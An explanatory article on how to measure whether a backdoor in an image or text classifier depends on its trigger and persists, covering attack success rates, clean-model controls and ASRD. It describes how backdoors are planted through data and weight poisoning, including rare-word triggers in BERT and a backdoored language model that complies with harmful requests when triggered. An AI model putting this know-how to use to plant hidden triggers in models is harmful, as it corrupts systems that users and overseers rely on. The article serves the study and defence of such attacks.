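# Measuring whether a backdoor in an image or text classifier depends on its trigger, and whether it persists

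## What a backdoor is and what an evaluator has to show

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a classifier during training. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by the object in them, or film reviews into positive and negative. A backdoored classifier works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. It then outputs the target label, which the attacker chose in advance. The usual acceptance test for a classifier measures its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a backdoored model can pass easily because those inputs do not contain the trigger.

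Researchers who study backdoors therefore need other measurements. They have to show that the trigger, and nothing else in the input, causes the target label, and measure how much of the effect remains after further training or an attempt to remove the backdoor. In most of this work the evaluator knows the trigger, often from having built the backdoored model. Finding an unknown trigger in someone else's model is a different and harder problem.

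### A square in the corner and a rare word

Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits, and an attacker adds training images that have a small bright square in the bottom right corner and are all labelled with one digit the attacker has chosen. The trained model reads ordinary digits correctly but answers with the chosen digit when the square is present. This is data poisoning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. A classifier trained on such data is a poisoned model. A clean model, used as the control, has the same design and is trained in the same way on unaltered data. The poisoning rate is the altered share of the training set. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that some attackers relabel the altered examples and others leave the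 labels as they were ("clean-label" poisoning).

The digit experiment comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used either a small pattern of bright pixels or a single bright pixel as the trigger. They first checked that the corner where the trigger goes is dark in every unaltered image, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. The poisoned models' error on ordinary digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the clean model's, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits were not given the target label. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and a poisoned traffic-sign model called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. NIST calls *BadNets* the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor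 Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, trace backdoors in neural networks back to 2013, but also date the spread of the idea from 2017, when two other groups published similar attacks.

In text, the trigger can be a word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used meaningless strings such as "cf". One review in their test set called a film "lifeless", and the model's predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.10%. Inserting "cf" before that word raised it to 100%. They chose rare strings because a common word would activate the backdoor in unrelated reviews, where someone would notice, and because later training would probably overwrite what the model had learned about a common word. The attack was also less direct than the one on digits. The attacker poisoned a general-purpose language model, BERT, and the user then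 trained it on clean reviews. So "poisoned model" has to include a model that inherited its backdoor from poisoned starting weights.

### The trigger as a function

Write x for an input, y for its true label, t for the target label and f for the classifier, so that f(x) is the label the model gives. Let T be the trigger function: T(x) is the input x with the trigger added. A function is the right object because triggers are so varied. NIST's glossary speaks of "a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample", and this covers a pasted square, a faint picture blended over a whole photograph, a slight warping of the image and an inserted word. A backdoor is meant to satisfy two conditions:

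f(x) = y

f(T(x)) = t

The first condition keeps the attack hidden, and the second makes it work. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) states the same two conditions but restricts the second to "eligible" inputs. The restriction matters because a picture of a dog that the model labels "dog" is no evidence of a backdoor whose target label is "dog", so the evaluator has to exclude inputs that already belong to the target class.

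Some backdoors also work on only part of the data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, to test detection methods. In some of the image models the trigger worked only on one source class, and in others it worked only in a certain place in the picture or only in a certain colour. If a trigger works only on stop signs, an evaluator who puts it on every kind of road sign will record a weak backdoor when the backdoor is strong but narrow. The evaluator therefore has to fix both T and the set of eligible inputs before counting anything.

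No real classifier meets either condition on every input, so researchers report the share of inputs that meet each one. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) gives averages for 33 poisoned image models of a current design. With the trigger added, 97.7% of images got the target label and 2.1% kept their original one. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 82.8%. These averages exclude models on which the attack succeeded less than 90% of the time, so they don't show the typical result of an attempted attack.

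Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, define how closely an attack must meet the two conditions by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one. They consider the poisoned model's expected error on ordinary inputs, and its expected error on triggered inputs when t counts as the right answer. The attack succeeds if both errors are at most the same constant multiple of the clean model's expected error on ordinary inputs, however large the training set grows. This criterion is theoretical and doesn't set a pass mark for a single experiment, but it implies that nobody should expect a backdoor to be perfect on a task where clean models are often wrong.

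### Adversarial examples and spurious correlations

The second condition can hold in a model that nobody has attacked, and there are two well-known ways for this to happen.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. To make one, an attacker searches for a change that fools the model, usually a separate one for each input, and doesn't need to poison the training. A backdoor attacker first picks a pattern and trains the model to respond to it, and the same pattern then works on many inputs.

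The contrast is less clear for the universal adversarial patch, a single computed pattern that fools a normal model on many inputs. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor and give two remaining differences. First, the attacker can choose any backdoor trigger, whereas the form of the patch depends on the model. Second, a trigger usually succeeds much more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular label. The second difference is only a tendency, so the first is more reliable, although attackers can also use an adversarial pattern as a trigger.

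Reese and colleagues found that the two kinds of failure behaved very similarly, so they made their test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. Detection methods still raised false alarms throughout the programme, and many of these were plain classification errors. The two kinds of failure may also be more deeply linked. Karayalçin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial searches against poisoned models tended to end at the target label, and searches that started from triggered images tended to lead back to the original label.

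The other way is a spurious correlation, where a feature in the training data tends to occur with a label but isn't part of what the label means. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a pair (y, a) of values of a label Y and an attribute A as spurious if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data. This definition covers any informative attribute, including those relevant to the label, so someone still has to judge which ones are irrelevant to the task. The paper also distinguishes the correlation in the data from the model's reliance on it, since a model may use only some of the available correlations. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) lists backgrounds, hair colour and coloured patches among the known cases in images, and a coloured patch that happens to occur with one class looks very much like a planted trigger.

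An ordinary object can also act like a trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes a normally trained model towards the label "tennis ball", and they cite a similar finding for deer antlers. They also planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding hats to pictures from other classes then pushed the model towards "cat". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patch triggers in a downloaded image model and similar weaknesses in a text model, neither of which had been poisoned.

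Khaddaj and colleagues argue from cases like these that a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They write that the tennis ball would count as a backdoor by most definitions. That is right if a backdoor is defined by behaviour alone, but if it must be something a person planted, we also need to know its history. Their argument is a serious obstacle for an inspector who receives a dataset or model of unknown origin, but a much smaller one for an evaluator who knows the trigger and can train a second model without the altered examples.

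### The causal question

For a single input, the evaluator wants to know whether the label would have been different if the trigger had been absent and all else the same. In symbols, the trigger made the difference for x if f(T(x)) = t while f(x) ≠ t. The evaluator can answer this counterfactual question directly by running the classifier on both versions of the input, and a fixed classifier will give the same answers if the test is repeated. Researchers in most fields can't do this. For example, a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. The basic unit of evidence for a backdoor is therefore a matched pair, x and T(x).

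It is hard to add or remove a trigger without changing anything else. A square added to an image hides whatever was under it, and an extra word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Deleting or masking an existing trigger can also change more than the trigger. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work on text classifiers for the point that filling the gap with a preset value can itself distort the output.

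A trigger can also make a classifier mislabel an image by damaging the image, regardless of any backdoor, and results from Karayalçin and colleagues suggest the size of this effect. They ran images through each model with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in activations at one layer, r = mean of [a(T(x)) − a(x)], where T(x) is image x with the trigger added and a(x) is the layer's activations for x. Adding r while the model processed images without the trigger sent 93.7% of them to the target label, which is good evidence that r carries the backdoor's effect. They then edited this direction out of the models' weights. The share of triggered images that got the target label fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, but only 64.7% of triggered images got their true label back, compared with 82.0% accuracy on ordinary images. They attribute at least part of that gap to the damage the trigger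 does to the image.

### Four measurements

Testing a matched pair on the poisoned model alone cannot separate the planted rule from such damage, or from a weakness that any model trained for the task would share, so the evaluator also tests the pair on a clean model. This gives four measurements, because each model is tested with and without the trigger.

Gu and colleagues reported all four figures for a traffic-sign model with three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. This version of the attack aimed to produce any wrong label rather than a single target label, so the figures are accuracies, and a low number means the attack worked.

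| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Poisoned model | 86.4% | 1.3% |

The poisoned model's accuracy falls by 85.1 points when the square appears. The clean model also loses 8.0 points, although it was never trained to respond to yellow squares. A report of the bottom row alone would have attributed that loss to the backdoor. The left-hand column is relevant to whether the backdoor would go unnoticed. The poisoned model is 3.6 points less accurate than the clean model on ordinary signs. The paper calls this difference marginal, but it might matter to a buyer with a strict accuracy requirement.

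When a backdoor has a target label, each of the four cells holds the share of inputs from other classes that receive that label. The bottom right cell is the attack success rate (ASR), the figure that papers quote most. A high ASR proves little by itself, because a broken model that called every review positive would also score 100%, and only the cell to the left would reveal the problem. The clean model's cells help detect a trigger that pushes any model towards the target label, as a tennis ball does.

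The film review experiment by Kurita and colleagues shows how to read a less complete set of measurements. With a trigger word inserted, the clean model called 4.2% of the negative reviews positive, and the poisoned models called all of them positive. Without the trigger, the paper gives only overall accuracy, which was 92.9% for the clean model and between 91.5% and 93.1% for models poisoned by an attacker with full knowledge of the user's training data. The clean model misclassifies about 7% of all reviews without the trigger, so it will call some negative ones positive anyway, and most of the 4.2% could be ordinary mistakes. The paper doesn't give the clean model's rate on the same negative reviews without the trigger, which would show whether they were.

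### Persistence

All four measurements describe a model at one moment. Persistence is a separate property, defined as how much of the backdoor's effect remains after someone trains the model further, compresses it, copies it or treats it to remove the backdoor. A backdoor that depends strongly on its trigger may not persist, and one that fires on only half of its eligible inputs might survive a lot of retraining.

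To measure persistence, the evaluator applies the same treatment to both models, then measures each one's accuracy with and without the trigger again. In 2017, Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of the poisoned American traffic-sign model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, and did the same to a clean model. The clean model's accuracy was 72.7% without the trigger and 70.2% with it, while the poisoned model's was 74.9% and 61.6%. The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the poisoned model and 2.5 in the clean one, which means that part of the backdoor survived the retraining. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches a version whose backdoor was strengthened before the retraining, so it is weaker evidence of how well an unaltered backdoor persists.

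Further training can change which effects of a backdoor can be measured, as well as how strong they are. The Swedish task had five classes and the American task had three, so an American target label would have had no direct counterpart, and the authors could measure only lost accuracy. A fall to zero in the measured effect is also ambiguous, because a backdoor can be dormant, meaning that the original trigger no longer activates it but its mechanism is still in the model.

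## Measuring attack success with and without the trigger

To measure a backdoor whose trigger is known, an evaluator needs a labelled test set that the model did not see in training. The evaluator measures clean accuracy on the whole set, then measures attack success on only the inputs whose true label is not the target label. Attack success is measured twice on these same inputs, once with the trigger added and once without.

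### The formulas and the procedure

As before, f is the classifier, y is the true label of input x, t is the target label and T(x) is x with the trigger added. Each bracketed expression below is a count of test inputs.

clean accuracy = (inputs with f(x) = y) ÷ (all inputs)

ASR with the trigger = (inputs with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) ÷ (inputs with y ≠ t)

ASR without the trigger = (inputs with y ≠ t and f(x) = t) ÷ (inputs with y ≠ t)

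*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gives ASR with the trigger as Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t]. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses the equivalent count for text classifiers.

The evaluator first excludes every test input whose true label is t. The evaluator then runs the model on each remaining input twice, first unchanged and then with only the trigger added. Saving both labels for every input is useful because the totals alone don't show which inputs changed label.

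*Under the Skin* (2026), a study of models that take both pictures and text, shows how much measuring ASR without the trigger can matter. For one of the attacker's targets, two of the models had an ASR of 100% with every trigger, but the rate without a trigger was already between 41% and 49% across five models. The trigger therefore accounts for a little over half of the 100% ASR.

Gu and colleagues described a user who sets a minimum clean accuracy, based on knowledge of the task, a simpler model trained in-house or a contract, and rejects any model below it. A model with a serious fault can pass this test if the fault affects only a small class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack without a trigger, in which 48 altered training labels made a vehicle classifier call 95.7% of trucks cars. The classifier's overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as the clean model's. Trucks made up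 about 3% of the training data, and in a test set with the same mix, getting every truck wrong would lower accuracy by at most 3 points. Measuring ASR without the trigger, with "car" as the target label, would reveal this fault, especially if the evaluator reports ASR separately for each true class.

Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, instead measured normal behaviour as the share of ordinary inputs on which the poisoned model gives the same label as a model trained only on clean data. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs, so this agreement rate can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. But two clean models trained from different random starting points will also disagree on some inputs, so the evaluator needs a second clean model to measure how much disagreement is normal.

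### Leaving out the target class

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes. The model is 95% accurate in every class and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels. The trigger has no effect, so each image gets the same label with or without it.

The model correctly gives the target label to 95 of the 100 images in the target class. It gets 45 of the other 900 wrong, and gives 5 of those the target label. An evaluator who keeps all the images counts 100 successes in 1,000, an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, while one who leaves out the target class counts 5 in 900, or about 0.6%.

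With K equal classes and accuracy a, a trigger that has no effect gets an attack success rate of 1/K if the test set includes the target class and (1 − a)/(K − 1) if it doesn't. The inflated figure, 1/K, is the target class's share of the test set and doesn't depend on accuracy.

The mistake distorts the result most when the attack is weak. Suppose there are K equally sized classes, the true ASR is s, and images of the target class keep their label when the trigger is added. The measured ASR is then 1/K + s(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, a true ASR of 99% becomes 99.1%, a difference nobody would notice, but a true ASR of 1% becomes 10.9%. Someone testing a removal method would conclude that the backdoor still worked on about a tenth of the images. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) leaves out the target class "to avoid errors" and reports that its defence cut ASR from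 nearly 100% to less than 1%. With ten equal classes and the target class included, even a perfect defence would have left a measured ASR of about 10%.

Definitions of attack success rate differ on whether to exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. The 2020 review by Gao and colleagues includes all test inputs with the trigger added. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) counts successes only among inputs from other classes but divides by the size of the whole test set, so a perfect attack on a test set with ten equally sized classes would score 90%.

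Even when the stated formula is right, published figures can also look inflated. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* tests models that take an image of a handwritten digit and a second number from 0 to 9, and output the sum or the product. The paper reports that one of the attacks, FTrojan, failed to implant a working backdoor in these tasks. Its formula leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, so the ASR for this attack should have been close to zero. The table compares the reported figures for an ordinary neural network with the share of all inputs for which the target label is the right answer, assuming that every pair of numbers is equally common.

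| Task and target label | Share of inputs with that answer | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| Sum, 9 | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sum, 13 | 6% | 5.9% |
| Product, 0 | 19% | 19.0% |
| Product, 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Product, 13 | 0% | 0.0% |
| Product, 24 | 4% | 3.8% |
| Product, 81 | 1% | 1.0% |

All eight figures match. The most likely explanation is that the calculation included the target-class inputs after all. Including them would hardly change the paper's highest ASRs, which are close to 100%, but a reported ASR of 10% or 19% is not evidence that the trigger had any effect.

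### The paired table of label changes

The two ASRs are totals, and they don't show whether the same inputs are behind both. To find out, the evaluator sorts the eligible inputs by the label each one received before the trigger and the label it received after. The following figures are invented, for 900 eligible inputs:

| Label without the trigger | Target label with the trigger | Another label with the trigger | Total |
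|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 380 | 430 | 810 |
| Wrong, but not the target | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Target label | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 435 | 465 | 900 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 435/900 (48.3%) with the trigger and 45/900 (5.0%) without it. The trigger flipped 405 inputs (380 + 25) to the target label, which is 45.0% of the 900 inputs. Another 30 inputs already had the target label and kept it, so they count towards ASR with the trigger even though the trigger made no difference to them.

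The gap between the two ASRs is 43.3 points, or 390 inputs, which is the 405 inputs that flipped to the target label minus the 15 that moved away from it. Those 15 are easy to overlook because the gap shows only the difference. A strong backdoor should hold inputs at the target label, so very few should move away. If many do, this suggests that the trigger disturbs the model's labels in general, perhaps by damaging the input.

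The table also shows that the model mislabelled 90 inputs before the trigger was added, and that it gave half of them the target label. If there are ten classes, an even spread of errors would give only 10 inputs that label. Poisoning might have biased the model towards the target label, or the target class might be easy to confuse with others. The evaluator would need to compare the model with a clean one to tell which.

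Some researchers count only the top row, the inputs that the model labelled correctly before the trigger was added. *DHBE* (2023), a paper on removing backdoors, defines ASR as the share of these inputs that get the target label with the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* uses the same definition to exclude errors unrelated to the backdoor. In the invented example, this definition gives 380/810, or 46.9%.

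This is a reasonable measure of what the trigger does, but it can't replace the two ordinary rates. An input that the model first gave its true label can't also have been given the target label, so ASR without the trigger is always zero under this definition, and the measure can't reveal a strong bias towards the target label. The set of inputs also changes from model to model. If a removal method makes the model less accurate, the rate after treatment may cover fewer and easier inputs than the rate before it. To compare models, an evaluator should use the same set of inputs for all of them.

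### Classifiers with only two classes

In a two-class task, a model that mislabels an input from the non-target class can only give it the target label. ASR without the trigger is then the same number as the error rate on the non-target class:

Pr[f(x) = t | y ≠ t] = Pr[f(x) ≠ y | y ≠ t]

This number isn't specific to backdoors, and it can be large. If a classifier is 95% accurate in every class and its errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, the number is 5% with two classes but only about 0.6% with ten.

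Results in *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) show why this matters for weak attacks. One attack used a Bible-like writing style as the trigger. When the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack had an ASR of 17.0%, and clean accuracy was 91.6%. If mistakes were equally common in both classes, the model would call 8.4% of negative reviews positive without any trigger, so about half of the ASR could be ordinary error. When the model sorted questions into six types, the same trigger had an ASR of 15.6%, and clean accuracy was 96.5%. If mistakes were spread evenly, ASR without the trigger would be only about 0.7%. Although the two ASRs are similar, the trigger probably accounts for almost all of the ASR on questions and perhaps half of the ASR on reviews.

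These are estimates, because overall accuracy doesn't determine the error rate on one class. If only a tenth of a two-class test set comes from the non-target class, a model can misclassify all of those inputs and still be 90% accurate. Tasks such as spam or hate speech detection often have very unequal classes, and an attacker usually wants harmful inputs to be classified as harmless. In these tasks, an evaluator should therefore directly measure ASR without the trigger rather than infer it from clean accuracy.

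### Label flip rate in text

Papers on text classifiers often report a label flip rate. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, name it and clean accuracy as the metrics for attacks on text classification. Kurita and colleagues calculated it by taking all the sentences with the non-target label, inserting trigger words and counting how many the model put in the target class. When the target is "negative", the formula is:

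label flip rate = (positive sentences classified as negative) ÷ (positive sentences)

Despite its name, the label flip rate is ASR with the trigger. The formula doesn't include the model's label for the sentence without the trigger words, so a sentence that the model already misclassified counts as a flip. In the invented table above, the label flip rate would be 48.3%, although the trigger flipped only 45.0% of the inputs.

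The amount of trigger in each input also needs reporting. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word into film reviews averaging about 11 words, three into social media posts of about 32 words, and 30 into emails of about 328 words. Their flip rates were measured with those amounts, and a single trigger word might well be less effective in a long email.

Rewriting a whole sentence can also change its true label. If the rewriting turns a negative review into a positive one, a model that labels it positive is right, but the formula counts this as a successful attack. Gupta and colleagues had people judge whether altered film reviews still matched their labels. The score was 0.80 for the Bible-like style and 0.62 for a trigger that forced sentences into an unusual grammatical structure. A score as low as 0.62 means the ASR may include many labels that a human reader would accept.

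### Attacks with several targets or none

So far every triggered input has had the same target label, which researchers call an all-to-one attack. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class. *WaNet* (2021), which used a slight warping of the image as its trigger, numbered the classes and made each one's target the next class along, with the last class going back to the first. If c(y) is the target for class y, the formula becomes:

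ASR with the trigger = (inputs with f(T(x)) = c(y)) ÷ (all inputs)

No class has itself as its target, so the evaluator doesn't have to exclude any inputs. ASR without the trigger uses f(x) instead of f(T(x)). The lowest success rate in these tests was 78.58%, somewhat lower than with a single target. The paper attributes the difference to the target varying from input to input.

In an all-to-all attack, an average ASR can hide differences between classes. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that such an attack on K classes amounts to K separate attacks that share one trigger, each with its own source class and target class. With ten classes, an average ASR of 80% could mean that every class flips 80% of the time, or that eight always flip and two never do, so distinguishing these cases requires the ASR for each class.

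Other attacks lie between the two types. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, studied attacks with several target classes and noted that researchers often assume these have low success rates. They raised the success rate by 16.4% on average on CIFAR100, a set of images in 100 classes, so an evaluator shouldn't assume a low ASR. In *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), the attacker can choose any target label at test time. A full evaluation has to try each input with every label except its own, because the rate for one target is weak evidence about the others.

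An untargeted attack, such as the earlier one on traffic signs, aims only to make the model wrong. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* measures its success as the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies once the trigger is added. Any error caused by the trigger damaging the input therefore counts as success, whereas in a targeted attack the damage would have to produce one particular label. This makes a clean model even more important as a control for untargeted attacks.

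### A recent study with three simple classifiers

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured backdoors in three older kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest of 100 decision trees. They used two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). From each they drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images, keeping the classes in proportion.

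The trigger was a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, and the target was class 0. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, which gave 18 poisoned models, and also trained a clean model of each kind on each dataset. To measure ASR, they correctly left out the target class, putting the square only on test images from the other nine classes and counting how many the model labelled as class 0.

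The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0.9667 to 1.0000. The lowest value came from logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST with 5% poisoning, where roughly 60 of the about 1,800 eligible test images did not get the target label. The random forest scored 1.0000 on MNIST at all three poisoning rates, and it was also the most accurate of the clean models on both datasets.

Clean accuracy changed little in most cases. On MNIST the largest loss was 0.0115, or 23 of the 2,000 test images. On Fashion-MNIST it was 0.0330, or 66 images, when the linear SVM's accuracy fell from 0.7665 to 0.7335 at 20% poisoning. In three of the 18 cases the poisoned model was slightly more accurate than the clean one. For comparison, Khan and Abusaqer gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training images without adding a trigger. This lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 0.0705, while the backdoor at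 the same rate lowered it by 0.0025.

A full evaluation needs the target-label rate for both the poisoned and the clean model, with and without the trigger. The study reports only one of these four rates, the poisoned model's ASR with the trigger. For the runs without the trigger, it gives only each model's overall accuracy.

Accuracy puts an upper limit on one of the missing numbers, the ASR without the trigger. The least accurate poisoned model, the SVM at 0.7335, got 533 test images wrong. Even if all 533 were eligible images labelled as class 0, its ASR without the trigger would be about 30%, against 99.4% with it. The same calculation puts the minimum gap between the two rates at 69 points across all 18 poisoned models, and at about 94 points for the random forest on MNIST with 5% poisoning. So the square clearly changed the poisoned models' labels. But a reader can't tell exactly how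 large the gap was, or whether poisoning made the models more likely to label ordinary images as class 0.

Readers also cannot conclude that the poisoning caused the whole effect, because the study does not test how the clean models respond to the square. This is a concern for the two linear models because Khan and Abusaqer standardised their input pixels, dividing each pixel's difference from its average by its usual spread. A pixel near the corner that is almost always black has a tiny spread, so a white square can turn into an extremely large input. A clean linear model might then give most of the marked images the same label, and if that label were class 0, the clean model would have a high ASR too. I would not expect this to explain results near 100% for all three kinds of classifier, but readers cannot check by calculating the attack success rate difference (ASRD) without the clean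 models' figures. The study also used one fixed random seed and gives no confidence intervals.

*BadEngram* (2026) reports all four rates, but for a language model, where success means complying with a harmful request. Of 115 requests, the backdoored model complied with 0.0% without the trigger and 67.0% with it. The clean model complied with 2.6% (three requests) without the trigger and 7.8% (nine requests) with it. The difference of six requests could be chance, but if the trigger does have a small effect on clean models, researchers could not detect it from the backdoored model's rates alone.

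## Comparing the result with a model that was never poisoned

ASR can be high without a backdoor, because a trigger may damage the input, change its true meaning or, like the tennis ball, push any classifier towards one label. An evaluator measures how often this happens by running the same triggered inputs through a clean model. A planted backdoor can't be the cause of any target labels the clean model gives.

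When many outcomes are possible, a trigger that merely damages the input rarely favours one of them. *When the World Lies* (2026) shows this for world models, which are learned simulators that help a controller choose a robot's actions. The study tested the attacker's trigger on controllers built on clean world models. On one task the trigger cut the controller's success rate from 81% to 52% but didn't steer it towards the attacker's chosen action at all. In a classifier with ten classes, damage would likewise spread the errors over several wrong labels, whereas with two classes every such error counts as an attack success.

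### ASRD and the experiments behind it

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a measure that subtracts the clean model's rate. They call it the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model|

Both rates come from the same triggered test inputs. The vertical bars mean that the result is never negative, whichever model has the higher rate.

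They suspected that ASR exaggerated the strength of text attacks whose trigger is a style or grammatical structure, which runs through the whole sentence and can't be cut out. They tested two such attacks and, for comparison, one that inserts a fixed word. The style attack uses a program to rewrite text in the manner of poetry, Shakespeare, the Bible or song lyrics. The syntactic attack uses a paraphrasing program to give sentences a chosen grammatical structure.

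The test data came from four collections: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), HateSpeech (posts from a white supremacist forum), AG News (news stories sorted by topic) and OLID (a dataset for identifying offensive language). The style attack was tested on the language model BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, and the syntactic attack on BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network. Each comparison used one model trained on clean data and one trained on partly poisoned data, with the settings from the original attack papers. Both models were run on the triggered test set. The results for BERT are below, with ASRD calculated from the two published rates.

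| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model's ASR (%) | Poisoned model's ASR (%) | ASRD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | HateSpeech | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 |
| Shakespeare style | HateSpeech | 89.56 | 90.67 | 1.11 |
| Bible style | HateSpeech | 89.55 | 90.67 | 1.12 |
| Lyrics style | HateSpeech | 90.75 | 90.93 | 0.18 |
| Poetry style | SST-2 | 79.45 | 93.35 | 13.90 |
| Shakespeare style | SST-2 | 85.03 | 91.24 | 6.21 |
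| Bible style | SST-2 | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
| Lyrics style | SST-2 | 85.34 | 91.49 | 6.15 |
| Poetry style | AG News | 82.27 | 95.64 | 13.37 |
| Shakespeare style | AG News | 86.51 | 94.55 | 8.04 |
| Bible style | AG News | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 |
| Lyrics style | AG News | 86.78 | 96.02 | 9.24 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Syntax | OLID | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Syntax | AG News | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 |
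| Inserted word | SST-2 | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Inserted word | OLID | 8.24 | 100 | 91.76 |

All these attacks have high attack success rates (ASR) on poisoned models, but those rates alone don't show how much poisoning contributed. On hate speech, the poetry style had an ASR of 88.55% on an unpoisoned model, and poisoning added 1.49 points. ALBERT and DistilBERT gave similar results. Across all 36 combinations of style, dataset and model, the largest difference in ASR between the poisoned and unpoisoned models (ASRD) was 17.76 points.

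The clean model's ASR also depends on the kind of model. On film reviews, the syntactic trigger had an ASR of 25.46% on the clean BERT model and 47.59% on the clean LSTM, so the ASRD was 72.72 points for BERT but 45.49 for the LSTM. The paper's table of ASRDs for the style attack is unreliable because it repeats the Bible figures for all four styles.

Shen and colleagues found two causes of the clean model's high rates. One was out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike the training data. They scored rewritten film reviews by how improbable they were under a language model, and 21.1% of the triggered test set counted as out-of-distribution. The other cause was that rewriting had changed the true label. They picked out suspicious sentences with a method for finding mislabelled examples, then read them. One of these sentences was "this is the great work of polanski", for which the target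 label, "positive", was correct.

These causes are plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Even if the clean model gave every out-of-distribution sentence the target label, those sentences would account for only about a quarter of its 79.45% ASR for poetry-style reviews. The AG News results are even harder to explain. A clean model guessing at random among that dataset's four topics would choose the target about 25% of the time, but the rates were between 82% and 87%.

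Gupta and colleagues, cited in the previous section, reported an ASR of only 17.0% for a Bible-like style on film reviews, even with a poisoned model, while the clean BERT model here scored 79.98%. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the two groups must have rewritten or selected their sentences very differently. An evaluator therefore can't use a clean model's rate from another paper, even for a trigger with the same name.

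### Three weaknesses of ASRD

Because the formula takes an absolute value, ASRD doesn't show whether a model's ASR is above or below the clean model's. Shen and colleagues also used ASRD to test a defence that blends pairs of training examples and shuffles their words. For the syntactic attack on BERT and film reviews, the defence reduced ASRD from 72.72 to 17.66 points. If the clean model's ASR was still 25.46%, the defended model's ASR could have been either 43.12% or 7.80%. An ASR of 43.12% would mean that a good part of the backdoor was still working, while 7.80% would mean that the defended model resisted the trigger better than a clean one. Keeping the sign would distinguish the two cases. It would also let chance differences cancel out when averaged over repeated runs, which absolute values can't do.

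A high clean rate also limits how large ASRD can be. If the clean model already gives 80% of triggered inputs the target label, even a perfect backdoor can add only 20 points. It is therefore useful to ask what share of the remaining inputs the poisoned model captured:

share captured = (poisoned ASR − clean ASR) ÷ (100% − clean ASR)

This formula assumes that the poisoned model gives the target label wherever the clean model does. An evaluator who has saved the labels can avoid the assumption by counting directly, using only the triggered inputs that the clean model doesn't give the target label.

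For the poetry style, the share captured is 13% on hate speech and 68% on film reviews, compared with 98% for the syntactic attack on film reviews. Shen and colleagues left hate speech out of their defence tests because the style attack there was too weak to count as a backdoor, and the 13% supports that decision. On film reviews, they were right that the syntactic attack is stronger, but the poetry backdoor was stronger than its ASRD of 13.90 points suggests.

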